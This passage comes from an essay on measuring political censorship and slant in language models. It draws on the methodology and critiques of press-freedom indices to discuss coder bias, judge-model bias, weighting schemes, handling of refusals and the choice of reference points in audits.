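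Errors that differ between groups do much more harm, because they can create a gap or hide one. Suppose a model refuses 20% of prompts in English and 40% in Thai, and the judge misses half the Thai refusals because they are polite and indirect:

| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 50% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Observed refusal rate | 21.2% | 21.2% |

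The audit would report that the model treats the languages identically. It could just as easily report a difference that doesn't exist. If the true rate is 20% in both languages but the judge's specificity falls to 90% in Thai, the audit will report about 28% for Thai and 21% for English.

Auditors therefore need a hand-labelled sample for each language, and ideally for each group of countries and each task. The sample has to include answers that the judge labelled compliant, because any refusals it missed are among them. If 20% of answers are refusals, a random sample of 200 contains about 40, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 9 points.

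A random sample also allows a simpler correction. If the judge labels 31% of the sample as refusals and the human coders label 36%, the auditor adds 5 percentage points to the judge's rate for all the answers in that language. This works even when the judge is inaccurate, although the corrected rate is then more uncertain.

Both corrections assume that the human labels are right. If every coder considers criticism of a king rude rather than political, agreement will be high and either correction will build their shared view into the result. This problem has affected media-freedom indices for decades.

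### How closely the indices agree

Becker and Vlad have tested the indices' reliability since a 2007 study with Nusser. They compared scores from Freedom House and RSF with those in the Media Sustainability Index from IREX, an American non-profit that scores countries using local panels and its own staff. They report correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means they have no such relationship.

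| Scores compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Freedom House, one year and the next | 0.96 |
| RSF, one year and the next | 0.94 |
| Freedom House and IREX | 0.87 |
| Freedom House and RSF | 0.83 |
| RSF and IREX | 0.78 |

The year-to-year figures are high partly because of how the organisations work. Freedom House's reviewers compared each new score with the previous one, so an old mistake could persist and make the index look reliable. But the scores did change over time. The ratings for 1981 and 2008 have a correlation of only 0.57, and the index reflected the collapse of communism in central and eastern Europe.

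Two organisations' scores can correlate perfectly even if they disagree about every country, as would happen if RSF scored every country 20 points more harshly than Freedom House did. A high worldwide correlation is also fairly easy to get, because almost any rater will put Norway above North Korea. It doesn't show how well the indices agree about countries with similar scores, which an auditor needs to know when judging whether Thailand is more restrictive than Turkey.

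Freedom House's and RSF's ratings became more alike between 2002 and 2014, mainly because RSF's moved towards Freedom House's. One possible reason is that the internet made abuses against journalists easier to document, giving both organisations better evidence. The ratings could also have converged because RSF revised its questionnaire in 2013, or because raters can read each other's published scores. RSF's ratings may have moved more because they were less accurate to begin with, or because RSF adopted more of Freedom House's assumptions.

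A simple model shows why the correlation can't settle this. Suppose that each index's score is the sum of the true level of freedom (T), an error that both indices share (S) and an error of its own (E). If these vary independently and the two indices are equally noisy, their correlation is:

r = (var T + var S) / (var T + var S + var E)

A correlation of 0.83 could mean that the truth accounts for 83% of the variation in the scores, with no shared error, or that it accounts for 60% and a shared prejudice for 23%.

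To tell these apart, researchers need to compare the ratings with those of people who are unlikely to share the prejudice. The African Media Barometer, in which Africans rate their own countries by African criteria, is one possible source. Its scores for 2006 and 2007 correlated at 0.69 with Freedom House's and 0.72 with RSF's. This agreement is reassuring, but the barometer covers few countries and its raters are also experts.

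Public opinion is another possible check on the scores. In 2010, the polling company Gallup asked people whether the media in their country were free. Their answers correlated at 0.74 with Freedom House's scores and 0.59 with RSF's. In earlier polls, the correlation ranged from about 0.25 in a BBC poll of 14 countries to more than 0.7 in another organisation's poll of 20, probably because the BBC's question was more complicated. Public opinion is an imperfect check because people whose government controls the news may not know what news is kept from them.

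Becker and Vlad conclude that the political orientation of Freedom House and RSF has very little effect on their scores. The evidence makes it unlikely that the two have strong biases in different directions. It is weaker evidence against a shared bias, because both are Western organisations that campaign for press freedom.

### Ideology, money and allies

Researchers often complain that the indices share a Western or pro-market outlook. Giannone and De Frutos (2016), in *Measuring Freedom of Information*, surveyed 36 experts and interviewed 18 of them in depth. About 62% thought economic interests were easy to identify in how organisations develop media indicators, and 81% considered political interests relevant to the funding, although these percentages fit 37 respondents better than 36.

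The survey is good evidence that experts are suspicious, but it can't show whether interests changed any country's score. The experts weren't a random sample, and 19 of them had worked on or analysed UNESCO's Media Development Indicators, an alternative to the three big indices. Those 19 had a stake in the comparison, though they may also have had good reasons to prefer UNESCO's indicators.

The scoring rules are stronger evidence. State ownership of the media could add up to 6 of 100 points to a country's Freedom House score, where more points meant less freedom, while private ownership could add only 3. Giannone and De Frutos see an ideological bias in this, because the rules treat the state as the greater threat whatever the political system. A defender could reply that a state that owns newspapers can also arrest journalists at other papers. This disagreement is about how to define press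 freedom, and neutral coders who followed the rules would still produce the same tilt.

Funding is a more direct reason to suspect bias. Giannone and De Frutos list the US government among Freedom House's funders and the French prime minister's office among RSF's. Freedom House answers that other sources pay for its surveys. Burgess found that many academics who criticise the indices for Western bias still consider them useful and reasonably consistent. But the publisher of his review is also an interested party. It is a media-assistance centre at the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress largely funds.

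The political scientist Steiner tested Freedom House's democracy ratings for bias. He compared them with several alternative indices and checked whether countries with closer ties to the United States tended to score better with Freedom House than on the other indices. He found strong and consistent evidence that Freedom House favoured these countries before 1988. The evidence for the years after 1989 was weaker and depended more on the method.

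Most of Steiner's later data end in 2000, so they offer little evidence about the ratings that auditors use now. He also set aside the question of whether all the indices share a bias, and his method can't detect one because he measured Freedom House against others based on a similar idea of democracy.

More recently, the Heritage Foundation's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* (2018) argued that Freedom House's reports on five countries are biased against mainstream conservative parties. One complaint is that Freedom House criticised a 2015 bill requiring landlords to check tenants' immigration status. Whether such a law makes a country less free again depends on how freedom is defined. An index could favour American allies and disfavour conservative parties at the same time, so complaints from both left and right don't show that the scores are balanced.

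### Raters from inside and outside a country

Bias can also come from the individual rater. *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (Bush and Platas, 2024) reports a survey that asked experts on Uganda to score the country using Freedom House's 25 questions on political rights and civil liberties. Of the 220 people invited, 118 answered at least some of the questions. On a 100-point scale, Ugandans rated their country about 11 points higher than foreigners did. The foreigners' average put Uganda on the border between Not Free and Partly Free, while the Ugandans' average put it well within Partly Free.

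Even after Bush and Platas controlled for profession, gender, political ideology and knowledge of Ugandan politics, Ugandans gave higher scores, most clearly on civil liberties. But their study had no review meetings like Freedom House's, and discussion might have narrowed the gap.

They then examined V-Dem's data, which covers 180 countries and nearly 2,300 raters. National and foreign raters differed significantly on 57 of 71 indicators. Nationals were more positive on 43 and more negative on 14, so simple patriotism can't explain all the differences. The six media indicators were among the least affected, with nationals more positive on one, more negative on one and no different on four.

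Bush and Platas leave open which group is right. Nationals may know more, or they may be defending their country. Foreigners can compare more countries, but they rely more on international news and reports. If those reports include other indices, foreign raters agree partly because they have read the same things.

The Uganda result is a warning against using a different kind of coder for each country in an audit. If Thai coders score the answers about Thailand and British coders score those about Britain, a difference in scores could come from the coders. If British coders score both, they may miss an insult or evasion that a Thai reader would notice. It is better to have coders of each nationality score some answers about both countries.

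### How V-Dem allows for strict and lenient coders

V-Dem's statistical model uses such overlaps to estimate how strict each expert is. Ratings often run from 0 to 4, and the model assumes that each country has a true level, z, which nobody observes directly. The probability that coder j gives a rating of k or lower is:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τⱼₖ − βⱼz)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The threshold τⱼₖ marks where the coder moves from a rating of k to the next one up, so a stricter coder has higher thresholds. βⱼ is the coder's reliability, or how closely the ratings follow the true level.

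Two coders with a β of 1 can rate the same country differently if their thresholds differ. If the country's true level is 0.8, a lenient coder whose threshold between 2 and 3 is 0.5 will give it at least a 3 about 62% of the time, while a strict coder whose threshold is 1.2 will do so about 34% of the time. If each coder rated a different country at that same true level, the lenient coder's country would tend to look freer in the raw ratings.

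The model can't correct for this unless something connects the two coders. V-Dem therefore has some experts rate more than one country. If the lenient coder rates Kenya and Uganda, and the strict coder rates Uganda and Rwanda, their ratings of Uganda show how much their standards differ. The model can then put Kenya and Rwanda on the same scale.

Anchoring vignettes can link coders' ratings even when each coder knows only one country. Every coder rates the same short descriptions of invented situations, such as an election in which one party controls television, so differences in these ratings should come from the coders. When Bush and Platas gave their experts on Uganda six vignettes about elections and free speech, Ugandan and foreign experts rated them differently, particularly the ones about elections. At least some of the disagreement about Uganda may therefore reflect different ideas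 of democracy.

Vignettes work only if coders judge their own country by the standards they apply to an invented one. A coder who is strict about the vignette may still excuse the same conduct by a government they support. Vignettes can't detect this favouritism, but having several coders rate the same real countries might.

An auditor could use the same method with model answers. Every coder, human or machine, would rate about 30 anchor answers in addition to their own share. The anchors would include clear refusals, one-sided answers and borderline evasions, and some would be about invented countries. A coder who rates the anchors half a point more slanted than other coders do is probably also harsher on the real answers, and the auditor can adjust for this.

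### When every coder changes together

The V-Dem model assumes that a coder's standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng question that assumption in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. V-Dem and Freedom House both report a global decline in democracy over the past decade. Little and Meng looked instead at facts that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections and how often leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of decline. They suggest that news coverage of democratic collapse may have made experts more pessimistic.

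V-Dem usually has five to ten expert coders per observation, and their ratings typically have a standard deviation of 20–25% of the scale, or nearly one point on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaging reduces the effect of this disagreement, but it can't remove an error that every coder makes.

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied for V-Dem that Little and Meng measured something else. V-Dem's electoral index has a correlation of 0.56 with Little and Meng's among country-years that V-Dem rates as less democratic (below 0.4 on its scale from 0 to 1), but 0.16 among those above 0.4. Modern leaders often weaken courts and newspapers without cancelling elections, and a count of election results can miss that.

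Killings and jailings of journalists are easy to count, but the counts can be a poor measure of press freedom. Little and Meng, using data from the Committee to Protect Journalists, found that killings worldwide had fallen since the early 2000s while imprisonments had risen. The committee recorded far fewer killings in Russia after 2010 than before, even though Russian journalists became much less free. A count of refusals is likewise a poor measure of a language model's slant.

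Knutsen and colleagues also defend the experts. V-Dem asks about specific matters such as election violence and defines each possible answer, which leaves less room for an expert's general mood to affect the ratings. V-Dem's statistical model gives less weight to an expert whose ratings move in a different direction from everyone else's. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked new experts on recent years to rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they don't judge the present in isolation. Knutsen and colleagues looked for evidence that the ratings had become more pessimistic and found none.

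But they concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter at once, the model probably couldn't correct for it. So Little and Meng's suspicion about V-Dem is plausible but unproven. The case against Freedom House may be stronger. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which relates expert scores to observable facts, found that Freedom House's scores in particular did not follow recent changes in those facts. The paper estimates that the average level of democracy has stayed the same or fallen modestly.

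Replying to their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) accept that democracy is declining in at least some countries. The two sides disagree about the global average and how much of its change comes from the experts. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2025) uses the dispute to separate three aspects of objectivity, which is helpful because a measure can be free of personal judgement and still be inaccurate.

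Auditors of language models can keep old answers and have new coders rate them without knowing the date, whereas V-Dem can't return to 2012 to see whether today's experts would have been harsher then. Suppose the average slant score rises from 2.4 to 2.9 between two audits, and a new judge model rates the old answers 2.8 on average. The change of judge then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5-point rise. This check matters whenever a company updates the judge model, which can happen several times a year.

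### Judge models

A judge model can have the same biases as the models it rates. If American models have all learned to treat the US government's position on Taiwan as neutral, an American judge will probably rate their answers as balanced. A Chinese judge may treat Beijing's position as neutral. Either judge could still have a kappa near 1 when rating the same answers twice.

Language models also tend to rate their own writing, and that of closely related models, above other text of similar quality. This bias affects some comparisons in an audit more than others. Waight and colleagues used judges from the same company as the models, but each judge compared two answers from a single model, so a bias toward its own family would favor both equally. The design is much weaker for comparing Claude's language gap with GPT's, because different judges produced the two figures.

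When an audit compares companies, every judge should rate every model. Suppose an American and a Chinese judge score how far answers favour China's government, from 1 to 5:

| | American model's answers | Chinese model's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American judge | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Chinese judge | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Both judges rate the Chinese model as more favourable to the government, which is good evidence that it is, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. The average gap is 1.0, which is correct only if the two judges are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. Testing this would require people of several nationalities to label a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer.

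In Lipphardt and colleagues' comparison of web and API answers, an auditor who used only one judge could have reported a modest effect or a large one, depending on whether that judge was GPT-4o or Claude.

A mixed panel is better than a single judge only if its members differ enough. Three American judges and one Chinese judge will usually produce an American majority. A statistical model like V-Dem's may make this worse, since it gives less weight to coders who disagree with the rest. If only the Chinese judge recognises a polite Chinese evasion, the model could give that judge less weight even though it is right. The auditor should publish each judge's results alongside the combined score.

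Some judges may refuse to work on the material that matters most, as Doubao did with most of Liu and colleagues' prompts about political organising in China. If an auditor dropped those cases, Doubao's ratings would cover mainly harmless ones, and its agreement with other judges would look better than it was. Human coders should rate the refused cases, and the auditor should report how many there were.

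Judges can also react to clues unrelated to the answer's content. The model's name is easy to remove, but the language of an answer can also reveal its origin. Translating the answers into one language, as Waight and colleagues did, removes that clue but may soften a slanted phrase, so it is worth having some bilingual coders rate the originals to check that the result is similar.

### Coders who could face punishment

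Researchers usually check judge models against human coders, but coders in countries such as Thailand and China may face the same risk of punishment as people who help write the prompts. Fear could make them mark a critical answer as slanted or leave the project.

Keeping coders anonymous reduces the danger to them but makes their bias harder to study. V-Dem protects its experts by not revealing where those from outside the rated country were born or live. Bush and Platas therefore couldn't test whether, say, experts from neighbouring countries rate a country differently from Americans. An audit with only a few coders per country could publish just the number of coders from each region and let an independent researcher check the details in confidence.

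Auditors can also recruit people who have moved abroad. They know the language and the politics and are usually safer, although relatives at home may still be at risk. But people who left because of the government may judge it more harshly than people who stayed. Anchor answers can reveal part of that difference. Narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions the army, also help because they leave less room for fear or anger than asking whether the answer is fair.

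No coder should have to rate material that would be illegal for them to possess. If this leaves an auditor with no coders inside a country, the auditor should say so next to that country's results. Otherwise, readers can't tell that the people most familiar with its politics had no part in the coding.

### Sponsors with a stake

The organisation that pays for an audit may want a particular result. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for tests of Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

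The finding is probably right about the direction, since it agrees with the academic comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o by Waight and colleagues. The government's interest matters more for what the test left out. Questions built from the Chinese party's narratives can't measure how often American models repeat misleading claims by the US government, so the result doesn't support a general ranking of political bias.

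A sponsor can influence an audit without interfering in the coding, by choosing the questions and models or deciding whether to publish. Giannone and De Frutos cite a World Bank specialist's observation that organisations are reluctant to publish evaluations that go against their interests. That kind of selection would not show up in agreement statistics such as kappa or alpha. An auditor can limit it by announcing the models, prompts and coding rules before testing and promising to publish whatever the result.

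The Oversight Board also has a stake, since Meta funds it through a trust and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models it tested. The published results don't suggest favouritism. Llama refused 30% of the requests for critical material about restrictive countries and none of those about permissive ones, which was among the larger gaps in the audit.

Replacing the sponsor does not necessarily solve the problem. UNESCO designed its media indicators to be politically neutral, but applies them only with the cooperation of the government concerned, which can therefore influence its own assessment. A company that tests its own model for political bias has similar influence. When such interests are unavoidable, the most useful safeguard is to give the prompts, answers and individual codes to someone with a different interest, who can recode a sample and publish the disagreements.

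## Turning coded answers into scores and rankings

Two auditors can agree on the code for every answer and still publish opposite rankings, because they also have to decide how much each code counts. Suppose that out of every 100 political prompts, model A refuses 40, leaves a key fact out of 5 answers and slants 10. For model B, the figures are 5, 40 and 25. An auditor who wants a single score, with a higher number meaning more political content control, might average the three rates:

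A = (40 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 18.3

B = (5 + 40 + 25) / 3 = 23.3

With a weight of 0.6 for refusals and 0.2 each for omissions and slant, A scores 27 and B scores 16. A therefore looks more restricted than B, although equal weights reverse the ranking.

It is easy to work out where the order changes. If refusals have a weight of w, and omissions and slant share the rest equally, the scores are:

A = 7.5 + 32.5w

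B = 32.5 − 27.5w

They are equal when w is about 0.42. That figure is more useful than either ranking because readers can decide for themselves whether refusals deserve more weight than that.

Reasonable people will disagree about whether a refusal is worse than an answer that leaves out important facts, and better coding can't settle the question. Someone who needs a protest flyer gets nothing from a refusal. A student who asks about Beijing in June 1989 and gets a fluent account without the shooting has something to hand in, but may never find out what was missing.

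### Combining the categories

Equal weights also favour a model that answers nothing. A refused prompt can't produce an omission or a slanted answer, so a model that refused everything would score only 33.3. A model that answered everything, with omissions in 60% of its answers and slant in 50%, would score 36.7, even if some answers had neither problem.

An auditor can reduce this problem by calculating omission and slant rates only over the prompts that a model answered. Model A answered 60 of 100 prompts, so its omission rate becomes 8.3% and its slant rate 16.7%. Model B answered 95, so its rates become 42.1% and 26.3%. With equal weights, the scores become 21.7 and 24.5, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to less than 3.

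Omission and slant can occur in the same answer, so adding their rates may count one answer twice. The share of B's prompts with at least one of the three problems is 45% if all of its slanted answers also leave out a key fact, and 70% if none do. For A, the range is 50% to 55%.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | More restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 18.3 | 23.3 | B |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 27.0 | 16.0 | A |
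| Worst category only | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| Share of prompts with any problem | 50–55% | 45–70% | Unclear without the individual codes |

Averages let a good result in one category make up for a bad result in another. RSF used to limit this in its press-freedom index. In the 2017 edition, where 0 was the best score and 100 the worst, it calculated one score from its questionnaire (Q) and another for violence against journalists (V). The formulas that de Frutos and Giannone reproduce simplify to:

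final score = the higher of Q and 0.8Q + 0.2V

A country with a Q of 50 and a V of 90 therefore scored 58. If V was only 10, the country still scored 50, because the alternative, 42, was lower. So violence could only make a score worse. This rule makes sense for repressive countries, because a government that has closed every independent newspaper has few journalists left to attack. An auditor could apply the same idea to models, so that a low refusal rate never offsets heavily slanted answers.

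Some auditors leave the weighting to a judge model. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a judge to give each answer one bias score, with instructions that bias can include refusing, omitting key information or agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party. The judge might weight these differently from one answer to the next. The judge also lists the categories that apply, so readers can at least separate refusals from lies.

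NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported repeated claims and non-answers separately when it tested five Chinese models on ten false claims spread by pro-China sources in 2025. In English, the models repeated the claims 40% of the time and gave no answer 20% of the time. A combined failure rate of 60% would not have shown that the models repeated the claims twice as often as they gave no answer.

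Categories with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking. If refusal rates range from 0% to 60% across the models in an audit while slant ranges only from 20% to 25%, refusals will decide nearly the whole ranking. Auditors can rescale the categories so that each has the same spread, but then every model's score depends on which other models are in the audit, and adding one extreme model changes every score.

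### Averages over countries, languages and users

A score depends on the mix of countries as well as the mix of topics. A model that refuses 10% of prompts about each of ten countries has the same average as one that refuses every prompt about a single country and none about the other nine. Only the second pattern looks like protection of a particular government, which most of these audits are designed to detect. A cross-national score therefore needs to appear alongside the results for each country.

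Press-freedom organisations face a similar choice between counting countries and counting people. RSF's headline finding in 2026 was that more than half of countries are in the two worst bands. UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index* (2026), a summary by the UN's information centre for western Europe, adds that less than 1% of the world's population lives in a country rated "good". Norway and India count equally in RSF's figure, but Norway's small population means it hardly affects UNRIC's.

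For a language model, usage takes the place of population. If a model refuses 30% of prompts in Chinese and 5% in English, the plain average is 17.5%. If nine in ten of its users write in English and the rest in Chinese, the average weighted by users is 7.5%. The plain average suits an audit of the model's behaviour, and the weighted one suits an estimate of how much refusal the public encounters. Companies rarely publish the usage figures needed for weighting, so auditors usually have to guess them.

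A model's average score also depends on the conditions of the test. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of questions in several languages and gave them different information about who was using them. Chinese models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, and telling models that they were working for a company in the United States generally made their answers less favourable to China. A test with more prompts in Chinese, or fewer that mentioned an American employer, would have produced higher average pro-China scores from the same models.

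### Weights and bands in the indices

The weights in media-freedom indices also reflect opinions. De Frutos and Giannone contrast Mexico, where 163 journalists were killed in 17 years, with Cuba, where none were. RSF nevertheless ranked Mexico (147th) above Cuba (173rd) in 2017, because violence made up at most a fifth of a country's score. Someone who thinks the murder of journalists is the worst possible attack on the press would reject that order, but someone who worries more about total state control of the news would find it reasonable.

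Freedom House gave political questions more weight than legal or economic ones. Until 2001 it had a separate category for repressive actions, and the following year it moved those points into the political category. De Frutos and Giannone point out that weighting the questions this way means assuming that governments affect press freedom more than private companies do. They don't show that another set of weights would be more accurate, and this would be hard for anyone to show, because there is no independent measurement of press freedom to check the weights against.

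Sorting scores into bands can also misrepresent how far apart they are. In 2017, when Partly Free covered scores from 31 to 60, El Salvador scored 41, Guatemala 58 and Mexico 64. Guatemala therefore shared a label with El Salvador, 17 points away, but not with Mexico, 6 points away. Labels such as "open" and "restricted" would create the same problem for language models. An auditor who needs bands should fix the boundaries before seeing the results and mark every model whose margin of error crosses one.

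Ranks exaggerate some differences and shrink others. In RSF's 2017 index, Brazil was 103rd with 33.58 points and Ecuador 105th with 33.64. They were two places apart, but no questionnaire could reliably measure a difference of 0.06 points. The 26 places between Mexico and Cuba represented almost 23 points. *Measuring freedom*, a critique of both organisations' methods, argues that such indices make comparison easier by masking significant differences between countries.

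### When the method changes

RSF redesigned its index in 2022 with a committee of seven experts from universities and the media, according to infoDOCKET's *Reporters Without Borders Releases 2022 Edition of World Press Freedom Index* (2022). The new version redefined press freedom, used a questionnaire of 123 questions and made 100 the best score instead of the worst. RSF (2022) warned that "care should be taken" when comparing the new ranks and scores with those from 2021.

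RSF also changed the weight of violence. The tally of abuses now makes up a fifteenth of a country's total score, whether it raises or lowers that total. Under the old rule, a lack of violence could not improve a country's score. Now a country with no recorded abuses gets 100 for the tally, so if it averages 36 on everything else, its total is 40.3. This lifts it from the "very serious" band into the "difficult" one.

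Journalists still compared the two editions. Press Gazette's *World Press Freedom Index 2022* (2022) repeated RSF's warning, then gave the 2021 ranks for context. In The Diplomat's coverage of the *2022 World Press Freedom Index*, Catherine Putz argued that better ranks in Central Asia should not be read as better conditions for the press.

Hong Kong is the hardest case because its situation changed at the same time as RSF's method. Global Voices' *Hong Kong's press freedom plunged from satisfactory to a 'difficult situation'* (2022) reports that the territory fell from 80th to 148th after the security police forced two independent news outlets, Apple Daily and Stand News, to close. The closures certainly harmed press freedom, but we can't tell from the two ranks how many of the 68 places Hong Kong lost because of them and how many it lost because RSF was measuring something slightly different.

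To separate the two, RSF would have needed to score the same year by both methods:

total change = (new method, 2022 − new method, 2021) + (new method, 2021 − old method, 2021)

The first bracket is the effect of changes in Hong Kong, and the second is the effect of the redesign. If the new method would have ranked Hong Kong 110th in 2021, for example, the redesign would account for 30 of the lost places and changes in Hong Kong for the other 38.

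Comparisons across longer periods have the same weakness. RSF says that the worldwide average for 2026 is the lowest in the index's 25-year history, and UNRIC contrasts the current share of people living in countries rated "good" with 20% in 2002. Neither comparison is reliable unless RSF has recalculated the older editions using the current method, though press freedom may well have declined that much.

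An auditor of language models can avoid this by running the old and new versions together at least once whenever the prompts, the judge or the scoring rules change. Suppose that a model refused 30% of the prompts last year. This year it refuses 33% of last year's prompts and 41% of a new list. The change in the model accounts for 3 points of the apparent 11-point rise, and the new list for the other 8. The auditor should run both lists on several models, since a new list may be harder for some than for others. If nobody can run the old version any more, the auditor should start a new series and not join it to the old one on a graph.

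Adding new models can also change a model's rank when its behaviour has not changed. A model that was third of ten may become sixth of fourteen because three of the new models refuse less. Rankings compared over time should therefore include only the models tested in both rounds.

The *Cross-National Audit* extends an earlier study by Waight and colleagues to newer models. A panel of six judge models rated most of them, but GPT-OSS-120B alone rated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. A difference between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 could therefore come from the models or from the change in judges. Because GPT-OSS-120B was also on the panel, the researchers could compare the two versions using only its ratings.

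### What to do with refused prompts

Auditors who score slant have to decide how to handle refusals, which have no slant to measure. The *Cross-National Audit* compares each model's answers in English and in a country's main language, and records how often the local-language answer is more favourable to that country's government, leaders or institutions. It drops any prompt that the model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

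Imagine that both models were more favourable in the local language on 60% of the remaining prompts. The published scores would be identical, but they would rest on very different amounts of evidence. If m is the share of refused prompts and f the favourable share of the rest, the favourable share of all prompts lies between:

lowest = (1 − m) × f

highest = (1 − m) × f + m

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
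|---|---|---|
| Refused prompts | 33.6% | 2.5% |
| Favourable share if no refused prompt would have been favourable | 39.8% | 58.5% |
| Favourable share if every refused prompt would have been favourable | 73.4% | 61.0% |

The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. For GPT-5.5, it hardly matters how the auditor treats the refusals. For V4 Pro, the range extends below 50%, so the auditor couldn't tell from the answers alone which language produced more favourable ones.

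The extremes are unlikely, but refused prompts probably differ from the others, because models refuse some subjects much more than others. In the same project's comparison of Chinese and English, reported in *Model Audit*, V4 Pro refused 22.5% of prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. When models refused questions about a leader outside China, they often cited a policy of non-interference. Once refusals are excluded, the two models' scores may therefore cover different sets of questions. It would help to publish a second comparison based only on the prompts that both models answered.

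The original study instead sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and they typically lost to the full answer in the other language. If a model refused to discuss Xi Jinping in Chinese but answered in English, the study would usually have counted it as less favourable to Xi in Chinese, even though the refusal may have protected him from criticism. Dropping refusals removes this error, but readers can't tell how many were dropped unless the researchers report a separate refusal rate.

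An auditor can narrow the range by rewording a random sample of the refused prompts until the model answers them. If 80% of those answers favour the government, and refused prompts make up a third of the total, the estimate for all prompts rises from 60% to about 67%. Rewording may change the slant of the answers, so this works better as a check than as the main result.

### What zero means

A score also needs a reference point. In the comparison of languages, a share of 50% means that a model is equally favourable in both, though it may be biased in both. V4 Pro's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already favourable, describing China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy".

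*Cross-Model Audit*, another part of the project, deals with this by also comparing different models' answers in the same language. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, a method for turning the results of many pairwise contests into one scale. Each entry, such as "V4 Pro in English", has a strength s, and the probability that entry i gives the more favourable answer than entry j is:

P(i beats j) = eˢⁱ / (eˢⁱ + eˢʲ)

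By this measure, V4 Pro was the most pro-China of nine models in both languages. Compared with an average model, it would give the answer more favourable to China about 98% of the time, or odds of about 40 to 1.

Only the differences between strengths affect these probabilities, so the researchers have to choose where zero lies. For each country, they set it at the average of the 18 entries (nine models in two languages). Zero therefore means "as favourable as the average entry". Adding five more pro-China models would move zero and make V4 Pro look more moderate, even if its answers stayed the same. Readers also can't compare V4 Pro's score for China with its score for Russia, because each country has its own zero. Separate scales for English and Chinese would have the same problem, so the researchers linked them by comparing each model's own answers in the two languages.

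Vals AI uses a fixed scale from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values. Vals AI deserves credit for stating this viewpoint, since many audits have one and don't mention it. But a reader who doesn't share it would set the scale's zero point elsewhere.

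A score of zero on this scale doesn't indicate accuracy either. When Vals AI asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and listed documented abuses. Ozerov presents this as an example of criticism, so a model that answers such questions correctly will score below zero. A model that agrees with a true official statement, perhaps about the fall in extreme poverty, could score above zero. An auditor could fix this by deciding in advance what score an accurate answer to each question should get, then reporting how far the model's score is from it.

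Mixed answers score 0, and readers of Vals AI's results can choose to count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or exclude them. If a model refuses 20% of questions and averages 0.40 on the rest, these settings give it scores of 0.32, 0.52 and 0.40 respectively. If it averages −0.40 instead, its scores are −0.32, −0.12 and −0.40. Counting refusals as 0 moves every model's score towards 0, while counting them as +1 treats general caution as support for Beijing. The choice matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, since most other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead, according to Ozerov.

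In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a different kind of score, the share of answers that are balanced. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the study, says the company hand-picked 967 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Its judge sorted the answers into balanced explanations, official positions, evasions and refusals. Six Chinese models gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. With 967 questions, chance can't explain gaps that large. An inability to write balanced answers doesn't explain them either, because the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China.

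Here, zero means that a model never gave a balanced answer, but it doesn't show what the model did instead. V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. If it was one of the six models, at least 17% of its responses were balanced, or about half of the questions it answered. A model that answered everything and repeated the party line five times in six would also score 17%. Jarvis AI considers V4 Pro's refusals more transparent than repeating the party line, but the balanced share doesn't distinguish between the two.

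| Answer | Vals AI's lean | Aleph Alpha's balanced share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the official position | Towards +1 | Not balanced |
| Gives both sides | 0 | Balanced |
| Only criticises the government | Towards −1 | No obvious category |
| Refuses | 0, +1 or excluded | Not balanced |

A model that praised the Chinese government in half its answers and attacked it in the other half could score 0 on Vals AI's scale, the same as a model that gave both sides every time. Aleph Alpha's measure would separate those two models. But it treats balance as the ideal, which is doubtful for questions of fact. An account that gave equal space to the claim that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989 would be wrong even though it was balanced. Jarvis AI also notes that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, and so has a commercial interest in showing that Chinese models are unreliable.

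Even a carefully chosen zero point may not be neutral in another language. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the study measured where the supposedly neutral passages fell relative to passages written for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also tended to shift in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.61 between each model's pattern and the average of the others. Comparing models within one language is therefore safer than comparing a Chinese score with an English one, although a whole group of models can still be off-centre together.

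### Uncertainty in scores and ranks

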